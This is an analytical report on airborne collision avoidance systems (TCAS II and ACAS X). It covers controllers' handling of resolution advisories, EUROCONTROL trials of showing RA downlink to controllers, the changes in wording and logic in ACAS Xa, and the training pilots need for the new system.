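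Meanwhile, the controller may be trying to solve the same conflict. Many controllers have their own alarm, Short Term Conflict Alert, which warns them when aircraft are losing their required separation. According to EUROCONTROL, this alarm should come at least 30 seconds before the first RA, but sometimes it comes afterward. A controller who responds by ordering a descent may contradict an RA the crew is already hearing.

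If two aircraft are dangerously close and no pilot has reported an RA, EUROCONTROL advises the controller to order a turn, because a turn does not interfere with a climb or descent. This advice depends on all RAs being vertical, so it would be less safe with ACAS Xu and ACAS Xr, which can command turns.

### Which advisories controllers object to

Controllers most often complain about RAs that occur when an aircraft levels off 1,000 ft above or below another. If the aircraft in level flight climbs or descends in response, it may conflict with a third aircraft that the controller had separated from it.

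Such chain reactions are rare. At EUROCONTROL's 2009 workshop in Berlin, one of its specialists reported that deviations are typically 500 ft and usually less than 1,000 ft. He knew of two cases in Swiss airspace in which one RA had led to others, and one of those cases involved four aircraft.

Belgian incident reports show how often an RA looks unnecessary from the ground. They cover all reports by pilots and controllers in Belgian airspace.

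| Year | Useful RAs | Unnecessary RAs | Unnecessary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 36 | 54 | 59% |
| 2013 | 39 | 108 | 73% |
| 2014 | 32 | 105 | 76% |
| 2015 | 20 | 104 | 84% |

Belgocontrol attributes most of the unnecessary RAs to high vertical rates. But it judges necessity from the controller's point of view, calling an RA unnecessary if the controller acted correctly and the aircraft would have stayed separated if the crews had followed instructions. Taken literally, this definition would include an RA that prevented a collision after a pilot climbed through the assigned altitude. The table also counts only reported RAs.

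### Interviews about advisories to turn

Dean (2002), in *Acceptability and efficiency of lateral collision avoidance manoeuvres*, reports the only interviews found in which pilots and controllers answered questions about the same new kind of RA. Engineers were then considering a successor to TCAS II that could command turns. Nobody built it, but the interviews are relevant again because ACAS Xu and ACAS Xr command turns.

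The interviewers spoke to 9 pilots and 12 controllers, all with experience of TCAS. They first asked what would make a collision-avoidance system acceptable. They then showed simulated horizontal RAs, to the pilots on a realistic cockpit display and to the controllers in example encounters, and asked each person to score the RAs against their own criteria.

The pilots were clearly positive, but the controllers had no common view, and Dean doubted whether the method had worked for the controllers. TCAS is not a controller's tool, so they found its usefulness hard to judge, and they associated it with controller error. Some had such strong opinions about TCAS that they may not have considered the new RAs on their merits. They also said that the simulations were not realistic enough to judge. Dean recommended a separate study designed for controllers, in which any simulations would include the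 surrounding traffic. Without that traffic, a controller cannot tell whether a turn would create a new conflict.

A technical study in the same project gave controllers some reason for concern. In recorded encounters that vertical manoeuvres had not resolved well, simulated turns took aircraft an average of 0.4 nautical miles (about 2,400 ft) off their path and added only 0.05 nautical miles (about 300 ft) of separation at the closest point of approach. These figures do not apply directly to ACAS Xu, because a controller chose the direction of each simulated turn, whereas ACAS Xu takes its turns from optimized tables.

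The pilots' approval is also weaker evidence because they had only watched the RAs on a display. Most of the helicopter pilots who later experienced ACAS Xr's turns in NASA's simulator complained about them.

### Putting the advisory on the controller's screen

Some air traffic centres show controllers the same RA downlink data that analysts use to study compliance. *26 years of RA Downlink* (Licu, 2016) quotes the first TCAS II technical standard, from 1990, which already allowed for such displays. Interest in such displays grew after the Überlingen collision, when the German investigators recommended developing them.

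EUROCONTROL then ran three experiments to test whether the display would help. In the first, in November 2003, 30 controllers from ten European centres watched replays of traffic, acting as instructors supervising a trainee. Dehn (2009), in *RADE-1 Experimental Report*, compared a normal screen with three designs that showed RAs. The replays included RAs caused by pilot errors, controller errors, high vertical rates and false alerts.

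Most participants expected the display to help them anticipate manoeuvres and avoid contradictory instructions. The measurements gave little support to these expectations. With the display, controllers remembered better which RAs had occurred, as one would expect given that the screen had shown them. They did not understand the conflict or its later development any better, and eye tracking found no significant differences between the designs. Because the participants could only watch, the experiment could not test whether they would have given fewer contradictory instructions.

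The second experiment fixed that problem by having controllers direct simulated traffic. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2A Experimental Report* (2007) describes 48 successful runs with 12 controllers in late 2005. Half the runs used RA downlink. The team also varied whether the pilot reported the RA promptly or late, and whether the participant was the executive controller, who talks to the aircraft, or the planning controller beside them.

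| Measure | Effect of showing RAs |
|---|---|
| Instructions that contradicted an RA | None with the display, two without it |
| Losses of separation after the RA | Equally many with and without it |
| Response to requests from uninvolved pilots | No difference |
| Memory of RAs caused by a pilot's or controller's error | Better with the display |
| Memory of RAs caused by high vertical rates | No difference |
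| Workload | No clear effect |

EUROCONTROL used requests from uninvolved pilots to test whether an RA on the screen would absorb the controller's attention at the expense of other aircraft ("cognitive tunnelling"), and found no sign that it did.

The result for contradictory instructions matters most, because the display is mainly meant to prevent them, but it rests on only two cases. If the display had no effect and the two instructions came in separate runs, both would still fall in the half of the runs without it about a quarter of the time. The evidence that controllers remembered serious RAs better with the display is statistically stronger, though remembering a situation afterwards does not show that a controller handled it well.

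Nearly all participants saw clear advantages in the display, mainly for resolution advisories (RAs) that make an aircraft deviate from its clearance. They found it less useful for RAs before a level-off, which usually leave the aircraft on its planned path.

The third experiment, in January 2006, moved to the airspace around airports and involved only four approach controllers. EUROCONTROL's *RADE-2T Experimental Report* (2007) calls the results inconclusive. At low altitude, aircraft have to come closer together before TCAS II issues an RA, so the team struggled to produce enough RAs without making the traffic unrealistic. Two of the four controllers doubted that the traffic was realistic.

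With the display, these controllers rated their workload higher and their awareness of the traffic lower, and aircraft responding to RAs lost separation from a third aircraft more often. However, RAs caused by pilot or controller error occurred much more often in the runs with the display. Such RAs are harder to handle with or without it, so the experiment cannot show whether the display did harm.

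The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* describes later real-time simulations at Langen in Germany, with results released in 2014. They confirmed that the display was feasible but did not establish the best procedure, the display's contribution to safety or the final screen design. The team collected no quantitative results because its equipment could not reproduce authentic RAs. SKYbrary also calls this research inconclusive but says that no real-time simulations took place. SESAR's own account is more likely to be right about that.

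### What an RA on the screen leaves open

The strongest opposition came from IFATCA, the controllers' international federation. It argued that a pilot's spoken report lets the controller know that there is an RA, that the crew is following it, and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance. IFATCA thought controllers could not rely on an automatic message for any of this, because the information may be wrong or out of date when it appears. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, supported the display at the Berlin workshop because it could greatly shorten the time a controller is unaware of an RA.

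The service record supports part of IFATCA's objection. Crews fail to follow many climb and descend RAs, so a controller who sees "climb" on the screen cannot assume the aircraft will climb. The FAA said it had no plans to use the display, partly because of the confusion this could cause.

An RA can also affect legal responsibility, because the controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft that leaves its clearance to follow one. If the controller's screen shows an RA that the crew ignores, the controller may wrongly believe the aircraft has left its clearance and stop giving instructions it still needs.

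Lawyers from EUROCONTROL and DFS, the German air navigation service, suggested relieving controllers of responsibility once they are "informed of an RA", by whatever means. Belgocontrol's study rejects this because not every centre has a display that shows RAs, so a pilot would not know whether the controller had stopped providing separation. The display may also show a preventive RA, which the crew can obey without leaving its clearance and need not report. The controller would then stop providing separation for no reason.

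Centres that use the display mostly avoid the problem by treating it as information only. Under Hungarian rules, controllers must disregard it when issuing clearances, although in practice controllers usually wait for the pilot to confirm the RA. Czech controllers also remain responsible until the pilot reports, but they are trained not to contradict the direction on the screen. The Czech approach makes more use of the information, since the display was introduced to prevent contradictory instructions.

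### Where controllers see RAs

The table gives the most recent information found for each place. Much of it is old, and some centres may have changed their practice since.

| Place | Display of RAs to controllers | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | Shows the direction of the RA, for information only | 2017 |
| Hungary | Shows the RA in the aircraft's radar label, for information only | 2017 |
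| Luxembourg | In use since 2009 | 2017 |
| Belgium | In use; Belgocontrol's study recommended keeping it without the sound alert | 2017 |
| Germany | Under consideration | 2017 |
| France and the United States | Decided against it | 2017 |
| United Kingdom | The regulator does not allow it | 2017 |
| Tokyo | Introduced, then switched off | 2012 |

The British regulator objected that downlink does not distinguish RAs that pilots must report from those they need not, that messages may be missing or false, and that no procedures exist for using them. A paper for a 2012 ICAO conference reported that three of seven early users (Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff) had switched the display off. Early information suggested that one reason was that it added another alert to crowded screens. Japanese controllers had already found the many nuisance RAs disturbing.

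Experience elsewhere was better. Czech controllers had given no negative feedback by October 2009, a few months into their trial, and the display had helped them pass on traffic information. Licu, then head of safety at EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, says in slides that controllers at the early centres did not think the display made a big difference, but almost none wanted it removed. This is the best evidence that controllers accept RA downlink in daily use, but it comes only from centres that kept the display, and Licu does not say in the slides how the opinions were collected.

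In 2025 EUROCONTROL said only that "some States" use RA downlink, and ICAO still had no provisions for it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking lists Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and the UK as having introduced a newer ground system for collecting RAs. In tests, that system delivered valid RAs within two seconds and filtered out false ones. But the list does not show that controllers in all four countries see the RAs, and SESAR left operational use of the RAs for further work.

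### What ACAS Xa would change for controllers

No study has examined whether controllers would accept ACAS Xa, so anyone judging this has to infer it from how much the system disrupts traffic in simulation. NASA's ACAS Xu experiment used retired controllers, but their job was to make the simulation realistic for the pilots, so it is not evidence of controller acceptance.

ACAS Xa produced about 60% fewer RAs in the European validation of 2022, which gives controllers one clear reason to welcome it. The drop was even steeper in the level-offs that controllers complain about most. Core European airspace has 3.4 RAs a day, so a 60% reduction would leave about 1.4 a day across all its control centres.

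Many controllers may not notice the difference between ACAS X and TCAS II. An RA that tells a climbing crew to level off just before they would have done so anyway often causes no deviation and needs no report, so a controller without a downlink display may never know about it. Controllers will notice the benefit most where TCAS II would have moved an aircraft out of level flight.

A drawback of ACAS Xa is that it produced more large deviations than TCAS II in encounters with unequipped aircraft. The European recordings contained 28 more deviations of over 300 ft in these encounters, an increase of 39%. There were 986 fewer RAs across all the recordings, or about 35 RAs avoided for each extra large deviation. But if RAs in these encounters fell by about the same proportion as RAs overall, each remaining RA was about 3.5 times as likely as a TCAS II RA to involve a large deviation. Controllers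 would therefore have more disruptive RAs to deal with, despite having fewer RAs overall.

EUROCONTROL expects these deviations to trigger RAs in nearby aircraft only rarely, because encounters involving three or more aircraft are uncommon. But controllers have to keep aircraft much farther apart than avoiding a collision requires, typically 1,000 ft vertically. An aircraft that strays more than 300 ft towards the next level leaves less than 700 ft, so it can lose the required separation from a third aircraft without triggering another RA. The validation used only encounters between pairs of aircraft, so its count of large deviations does not measure how often this would happen.

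The reduction in RAs may also be smaller for newer Airbus aircraft. Many of them have a function that slows the climb or descent after a traffic advisory, to prevent an RA before a level-off. Airbus has fitted it to new A320-family aircraft since early 2021, but nearly all the recordings in the validation date from 2015 and 2016. As of April 2025, the function was not available on aircraft with ACAS Xa. An airline that replaced TCAS II with ACAS Xa on such aircraft would lose one way of avoiding needless RAs but gain another, and the 60% figure does not measure the net effect.

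Centres that display RAs will also have to change their software. ACAS Xa sends its RA reports in the same bits as TCAS II but assigns different meanings to them. The ground system must therefore first use another transponder message to identify the aircraft's collision-avoidance system and version. If it decodes an ACAS Xa report as a TCAS II report, the controller could see an RA that the crew never received.

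ACAS Xa broadcasts information about a current RA every second, as newer TCAS II units do, while older units repeat it only every 8 seconds. A centre that receives these broadcasts could keep its display more up to date than one that waits for a rotating radar antenna. Delays matter most when an RA reverses, because a display a few seconds behind could still show a climb after the crew has received the command to descend. ACAS Xa reversed its RAs more often than TCAS II did against unequipped aircraft.

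## How the differences from TCAS II were explained to users

No airline crew has flown with ACAS Xa, so pilots' expectations of it depend mostly on what they read. EUROCONTROL wrote its 2025 handbook to help train pilots and controllers, and based parts of it on an FAA booklet, *Introduction to ACAS X*. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), a circular for airlines and other operators, replaced guidance from 2011 that covered only TCAS II. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Manual (Doc 9863)* now covers the operational differences between the systems and recommended training. ICAO sells the manual, so many pilots will probably learn its contents second-hand.

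The guidance presents ACAS Xa as a large change to the logic of TCAS II, with a table of costs replacing the rules, but a small change in the cockpit. According to EUROCONTROL, the displays will be familiar, pilots should respond to every resolution advisory (RA) as before, and the same inputs will always produce the same advisory. The practical instructions are clear, but the explanations of the logic are less consistent.

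### What a crew would notice

In 2014 Rosenkrans told readers of an aviation safety magazine that pilots would get "identical" RAs on the same displays. The finished system comes close, though several commands and limits have changed. It still uses the old name on some aircraft, announcing "TCAS standby" if the transponder stops working in flight.

| Situation | TCAS II version 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
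| The aircraft is already climbing fast enough and should continue | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | "Climb, climb" |
| The same, for a descent | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | "Descend, descend" |
| The aircraft may climb or descend, but at no more than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 ft/min | "Monitor vertical speed" | Not used |
| The aircraft should stay level between several others | "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" | "Level off, level off" |
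| Shortest time from the first RA to "Clear of conflict" | 5 seconds | No minimum |
| Earliest weakening of an RA | After 10 seconds | No minimum |
| The other aircraft is climbing or descending faster than 10,000 ft/min | No RA | RA possible |
| A climb RA at the aircraft's maximum certified altitude | Sometimes suppressed | Not suppressed |

"Maintain vertical speed" is for a crew already climbing or descending at more than 1,500 ft/min in the right direction. The new wording, such as "Climb, climb", has the advantage of naming that direction. However, the same words also tell a crew in level flight to start climbing at 1,500 ft/min. A pilot already climbing at 2,500 ft/min who associates them with the lower rate might reduce the climb rate. The display shows which vertical rates to fly and avoid, so the pilot has to check it and not rely on the voice alone.

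The SKYbrary article *ACAS Training* lists RAs to maintain the current rate among those crews should practise. Instructors preparing crews for ACAS Xa would need to explain that a command to climb can now mean "keep climbing as you are". An airline that replaces TCAS II gradually would have pilots flying with both wordings, and they might have to remember the difference for years after training.

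The lack of time limits could also surprise a crew. ACAS Xa could in principle change or end a first RA before the pilot has moved the controls, although its online costs should make this uncommon. The FAA advises crews to follow a reversal immediately because the system is unlikely to reverse again. EUROCONTROL adds that ACAS Xa can, rarely, reverse twice in one encounter because of a change in which of two equipped aircraft may start a reversal.

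Crews flying near military areas may get more RAs than before, because ACAS Xa also responds to aircraft that climb or descend too fast for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL expects more crossing RAs against such aircraft. Crews who have heard only that ACAS Xa generally alerts less could mistake these RAs for a fault.

### Explanations that can mislead

EUROCONTROL explains that the optimization looks for a "cost-effective avoidance manoeuvre", but a pilot could easily take "cost-effective" to mean saving fuel or money.

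The FAA explains more simply that ACAS Xa alerts on the basis of "perceived risk" and filters out RAs where the risk is low. This explanation is easy to remember and often a good guide, but it would lead a pilot to expect the earliest alert in the most dangerous situation. In fact, ACAS X sometimes waits longer when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude.

A less accurate explanation has spread through the trade press. In a 2024 article by the US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a committee chair says that ACAS X processes hundreds of scenarios "through a Monte Carlo simulation" and picks the option with the lowest cost. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* repeated this explanation. A Monte Carlo simulation runs many trials with randomly chosen inputs. Developers test ACAS X in a similar way, but EUROCONTROL states that the onboard algorithm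 involves no randomization. A pilot who believes the NBAA's version might think that ACAS X could advise a climb or a descent in the same encounter, depending on chance.

EUROCONTROL's handbook could give a similar impression because it also describes ACAS Xa as estimating about 10 million possible future states every second. That figure probably refers to the size of the stored table, since a 2013 version had about 15 million states. In flight, the system needs only the table entries around its current estimates.

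FAA and EUROCONTROL guidance also appears to differ on tau. The FAA says that ACAS Xa does not directly use it, while EUROCONTROL lists it among the quantities used to look up an entry in the table. The FAA probably means only that no fixed value of tau triggers an alert. It adds to the confusion by defining the red RA symbol on the traffic display, for both systems, as marking an aircraft that has crossed a time or distance threshold, which is true only of TCAS II.

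Official and press explanations also differ on safety. The FAA says in one place that the designers of ACAS Xa meant it to reduce collision risk more than TCAS II does, and in another that the two systems reduce it equally. ICAO expects fewer nuisance alerts at the existing level of safety. In Rosenkrans's 2014 article, Castle, the engineer working for the FAA, suggested that ACAS X might be 10 to 20 times better at avoiding near mid-air collisions (NMACs) once separation had been lost. The simulation results in the same article show a much smaller gain, with an NMAC probability 40 to 60% of that with TCAS II, and the European validation later found a smaller gain still. Pilots who remember the early estimate may be disappointed by the finished system, even though it is an improvement.

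### Two aircraft, two plots

Holland and colleagues use a pair of plots to show the difference between the systems without mentioning costs. One aircraft flies level at 8,000 ft, and an equipped aircraft, also level, approaches it head-on. The horizontal axis shows the time until they pass, and the vertical axis shows the equipped aircraft's altitude. Each shaded region shows where the system would issue a particular RA.

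TCAS II issues its first RA about 26 seconds before the aircraft pass each other. The crew hears "Monitor vertical speed" if the aircraft are between 350 and 600 ft apart vertically, or a command to climb or descend if they are less than 350 ft apart. The 2013 prototype of ACAS X has a much smaller alerting region, and nearly all its RAs come later. When the aircraft are 500 ft apart vertically, the prototype gives no alert, whereas TCAS II always issues an RA.

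A pilot could work out most of the TCAS II plot from the published thresholds. Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, TCAS II issues an RA when tau falls to 25 seconds and the aircraft are within 600 ft vertically. It aims to have them pass at least 350 ft apart vertically. Two level aircraft 500 ft apart already meet that target, so TCAS II only has to tell the crew not to reduce the distance. If they are 200 ft apart, one has to climb or descend.

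Even the extra second has an explanation. At this altitude, the fixed distance D in the tau formula is 0.55 nautical miles. If the aircraft are closing at 400 knots, for example, tau reaches 25 seconds when they are 2.88 nautical miles apart:

tau = (2.88 − 0.55²/2.88) / (400/3,600) ≈ 25 seconds

At 400 knots they need 25.9 seconds to cover those 2.88 nautical miles, which agrees well with the 26 seconds in the plot.

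Engineers could not draw the ACAS X plot from a similar set of numbers, so they produced it by running the logic for many combinations of altitude and time. A pilot could learn from the plot that ACAS X tends to wait longer in this situation and does not respond to an ordinary pass at 500 ft. A crew used to hearing "Monitor vertical speed" in such a pass might otherwise think that the system had missed the other aircraft.

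A pilot could generalize too much from a single plot. This one assumes that both aircraft are in level flight, so it does not show that ACAS X never issues an advisory at 500 ft. If one aircraft starts to descend, a different plot applies. The 2013 development version used 25 values for each aircraft's vertical rate, so a full set would contain 625 plots just for the case where no RA has yet been issued. That version also differed from the finished system, which no longer uses preventive RAs that limit a climb or descent to a particular rate.

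Holland and colleagues also describe a single encounter that may be more useful for training. An equipped aircraft is descending while an unequipped one climbs towards it on a crossing course and then levels off. The two are meant to pass 500 ft apart. TCAS II first issues an RA to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then reverses it to a climb, then weakens it to "Level off". ACAS X alerts slightly later and issues only "Level off", which is what the crew intended to do.

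That example shows how waiting can avoid a series of confusing commands, and a pilot can follow it without knowing anything about optimization. But Holland and colleagues chose it to illustrate an improvement, and a training course that used only such examples would be one-sided. Crews should also see an encounter in which a late or mild first RA has to be strengthened.

### How well pilots can predict an alert

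TCAS II crews can use the published thresholds to roughly anticipate RAs. At 8,000 ft, for example, an aircraft less than 25 seconds away and within 600 ft vertically is likely to cause one. Crews can also see from the thresholds why a fast climb towards an assigned level can trigger an unnecessary RA, and why climbing more slowly helps.

These predictions are less reliable than the table of thresholds suggests. If two equipped aircraft are on either side of a boundary between altitude bands, both use the more sensitive setting. A crew at 9,900 ft that meets an equipped aircraft at 10,100 ft could therefore get an RA at 30 seconds instead of the 25 listed for its own altitude. TCAS II also suppresses some RAs if it can establish that the aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally, and it delays others. Pilots cannot easily judge these conditions from the cockpit.

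ACAS Xa has no list of alert thresholds for pilots to learn, as TCAS II does. The FAA publishes the TCAS II thresholds and says that ACAS Xa behaves similarly across the same altitudes. EUROCONTROL, citing ICAO's manual, reports that in a large set of simulated US encounters, ACAS Xa alerts came on average within 3 seconds of those from TCAS II. ACAS Xa generally alerted earlier in dangerous encounters and later in others, but the reverse could happen in individual encounters.

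That average covers only alerts that have a counterpart in the other system, so it does not help a pilot predict whether ACAS Xa will alert, which is where the systems differ most. Crews also cannot make much use of the rule about dangerous encounters, because they usually cannot tell in advance how dangerous an encounter is.

Developers could partly fill this gap by publishing typical alert times for common situations, such as a level-off 1,000 ft below another aircraft or a pass at 500 ft. The list would not give the rule behind the alerts, but pilots could use it to form expectations if it showed how much the times vary.

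### Do crews need to know the reasons?

The case against opaque logic is that people are reluctant to act on a command they cannot explain, especially if it seems wrong. An instructor can explain a TCAS II RA by pointing to the threshold that triggered it, but may only be able to explain an ACAS Xa RA by saying that one stored number was slightly lower than another. This could make an odd advisory harder to accept, and because RAs are so rare, a single bad experience could do lasting damage to trust in the system.

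Arguably, crews never needed to know the reasons for a resolution advisory (RA). The FAA wants an "instinctive, immediate reaction" to an RA, and a pilot who stops to work out tau will respond too late. TCAS II is also harder to understand than its table of thresholds suggests. Castle told the 2014 conference that only "a small set of people" really understood its detailed logic. Most pilots have therefore followed its advisories knowing only in outline how it works.

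This reply is convincing for the first few seconds of an encounter but weaker for what happens before and after. Training beforehand shapes what pilots regard as normal, and colleagues discuss the event afterward. If an airline's safety department cannot tell a crew why it received a strange RA, the crew may trust the next one less. But a threshold is not always a satisfying explanation either. When TCAS II issues a needless RA, telling the pilot that a straight-line projection crossed the 35-second threshold explains the alert but also confirms that it was unnecessary.

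In-service evidence suggests that knowing the rules does not ensure that pilots follow advisories. TCAS II has published thresholds, yet crews fail to follow many of its climb and descend RAs. Many surveyed pilots disregarded an RA because they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it, and a better explanation of the algorithm might not have persuaded them.

Unlike ICAO's procedures and the European rules, the FAA's circular allows crews to depart from an RA if they can ensure separation "with definitive visual acquisition" of the aircraft that caused it. Some of the US responses that radar studies count as non-compliance may therefore have been within the guidance. The phrase "the same expected responses" also describes slightly different duties in the US and Europe.

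Pilots in NASA's experiments with ACAS Xr objected to descents close to the ground without needing to understand the logic table. The evidence supports making advisories fit what pilots can see more than it supports explaining the optimization in detail. The system's opacity probably matters most when an advisory looks wrong, because the crew then has nothing else to reassure them.

### Preparing crews for silence

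After the 2022 validation, EUROCONTROL recommended that training material warn crews that some very close encounters produce no RA and that a timely traffic advisory (TA) does not always come before an RA.

It is sensible to warn pilots that ACAS Xa may not issue an alert in a close pass, particularly when two aircraft converge very slowly. Pilots who know this are less likely to conclude that the equipment is broken. They should still report the event, since it could be a real fault.

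EUROCONTROL's 2025 handbook includes both findings, but in a chapter on safety performance. In the paragraph on pilot training, EUROCONTROL asks instructors to pay attention to the timing and type of alerts but doesn't specifically mention close encounters that trigger no alert. An instructor who reads only that paragraph could miss the recommendation. The FAA tells crews that an RA can come without a TA, mainly when aircraft are closing fast vertically.

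Warning pilots that the system may not issue an RA could also lead them to manoeuvre on their own, using the traffic display, if they believe they may be left unprotected. The FAA advises against this because the display does not show the other aircraft's direction accurately enough. Training therefore has to explain that the absence of an RA can be normal without encouraging crews to choose their own avoidance manoeuvres.

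An optional ACAS Xa function can issue a TA for an aircraft that broadcasts its position but has no working transponder. Such a TA never becomes an RA, because the two systems cannot coordinate their manoeuvres. The display uses a different symbol for these aircraft, possibly with the text "TA-only", so that the crew does not wait for an RA.

### Modes that pilots select

ACAS Xo, the optional addition to ACAS Xa, lets a crew select one aircraft for the system to treat differently. The crew can use it for an arrangement that the main table does not account for, such as an approach to parallel runways. Of the recorded US alerts that Holland and colleagues analysed, 12% arose during such approaches.

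The two available modes work differently.

| | Designated No Alerts (DNA) | Closely Spaced Parallel Operations (CSPO-3000) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Visual separation, including visual approaches to parallel runways | Instrument approaches to runways at least 3,000 ft apart |
| Alerts about the selected aircraft | None | TAs and RAs from a modified logic |
| Alerts about all other aircraft | As usual | As usual |
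| Main limits | The crew must first see the aircraft, within 6 nautical miles | Only below 14,000 ft |

DNA switches off automatically if the two aircraft separate by more than 6 nautical miles, and is suspended if the selected aircraft becomes part of an encounter with several threats. Both modes need controls for selecting a target and equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions. Some aircraft may have the ACAS Xo software without those controls. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL noted that Europe had no approved procedures for using either mode.

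These modes could improve acceptance more directly than better explanations would, because they remove alerts that pilots have good reason to consider unnecessary. They are also safer than switching the whole system to TA-only mode, because the crew keeps full protection against all other aircraft.

But DNA makes the crew responsible for choosing the right aircraft and continuing to watch it. If they select the wrong one, or the right one turns towards them, the system does not warn them. The FAA notes that pilots can easily misjudge traffic by eye. For instance, a heavy aircraft flying slowly with its nose up may look as if it is climbing when it is level. CSPO-3000 reduces this risk because it still alerts if the selected aircraft strays.

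Crews would need more training for ACAS Xo than for ACAS Xa alone, because they would also have to decide when an alert would be unhelpful before knowing whether they will need it. With ACAS Xa, pilots follow the advisories, as they did with TCAS II.

### Whether training changes what pilots do

The UK CAA's guidance *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* attributes several operational issues in airlines' early use of collision-avoidance systems to deficient crew training. It sets training objectives ranging from the theory of operation to the handling of RAs. These cover versions 7 and 7.1 of TCAS II, so an operator with ACAS Xa would have to adapt them.

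In April 2025, the courses and presentations in EUROCONTROL's own training catalogue were also still all about TCAS or collision avoidance in general. For ACAS X, the catalogue referred readers to four articles, including the technical paper by Kochenderfer and colleagues on how the logic works. The articles could teach an interested pilot a lot, but they are background reading and offer no practice in responding to advisories.

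Rewording an advisory can sometimes help more than explaining it better. EUROCONTROL cites a study that found 15 cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005 in which crews responded to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by manoeuvring the wrong way. The designers changed the command in response. This is a reason to test the new uses of "Climb" and "Descend" with pilots rather than assume that a paragraph in a manual will prevent mistakes.

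The official guidance sets out what pilots should know, but it isn't evidence that they understand it or comply more often after reading it. A useful experiment would give one group of airline pilots a list of the changed commands, and another group the same list with logic plots and examples of encounters that trigger no RA. Months later, both groups would fly in a simulator without knowing when to expect an RA. One test would be a slow, close pass with no RA, and another would be a "Climb, climb" RA while the pilots were already climbing fast. The researchers could record what the pilots did and then ask what they had expected, since a crew may respond correctly to an advisory without understanding it.
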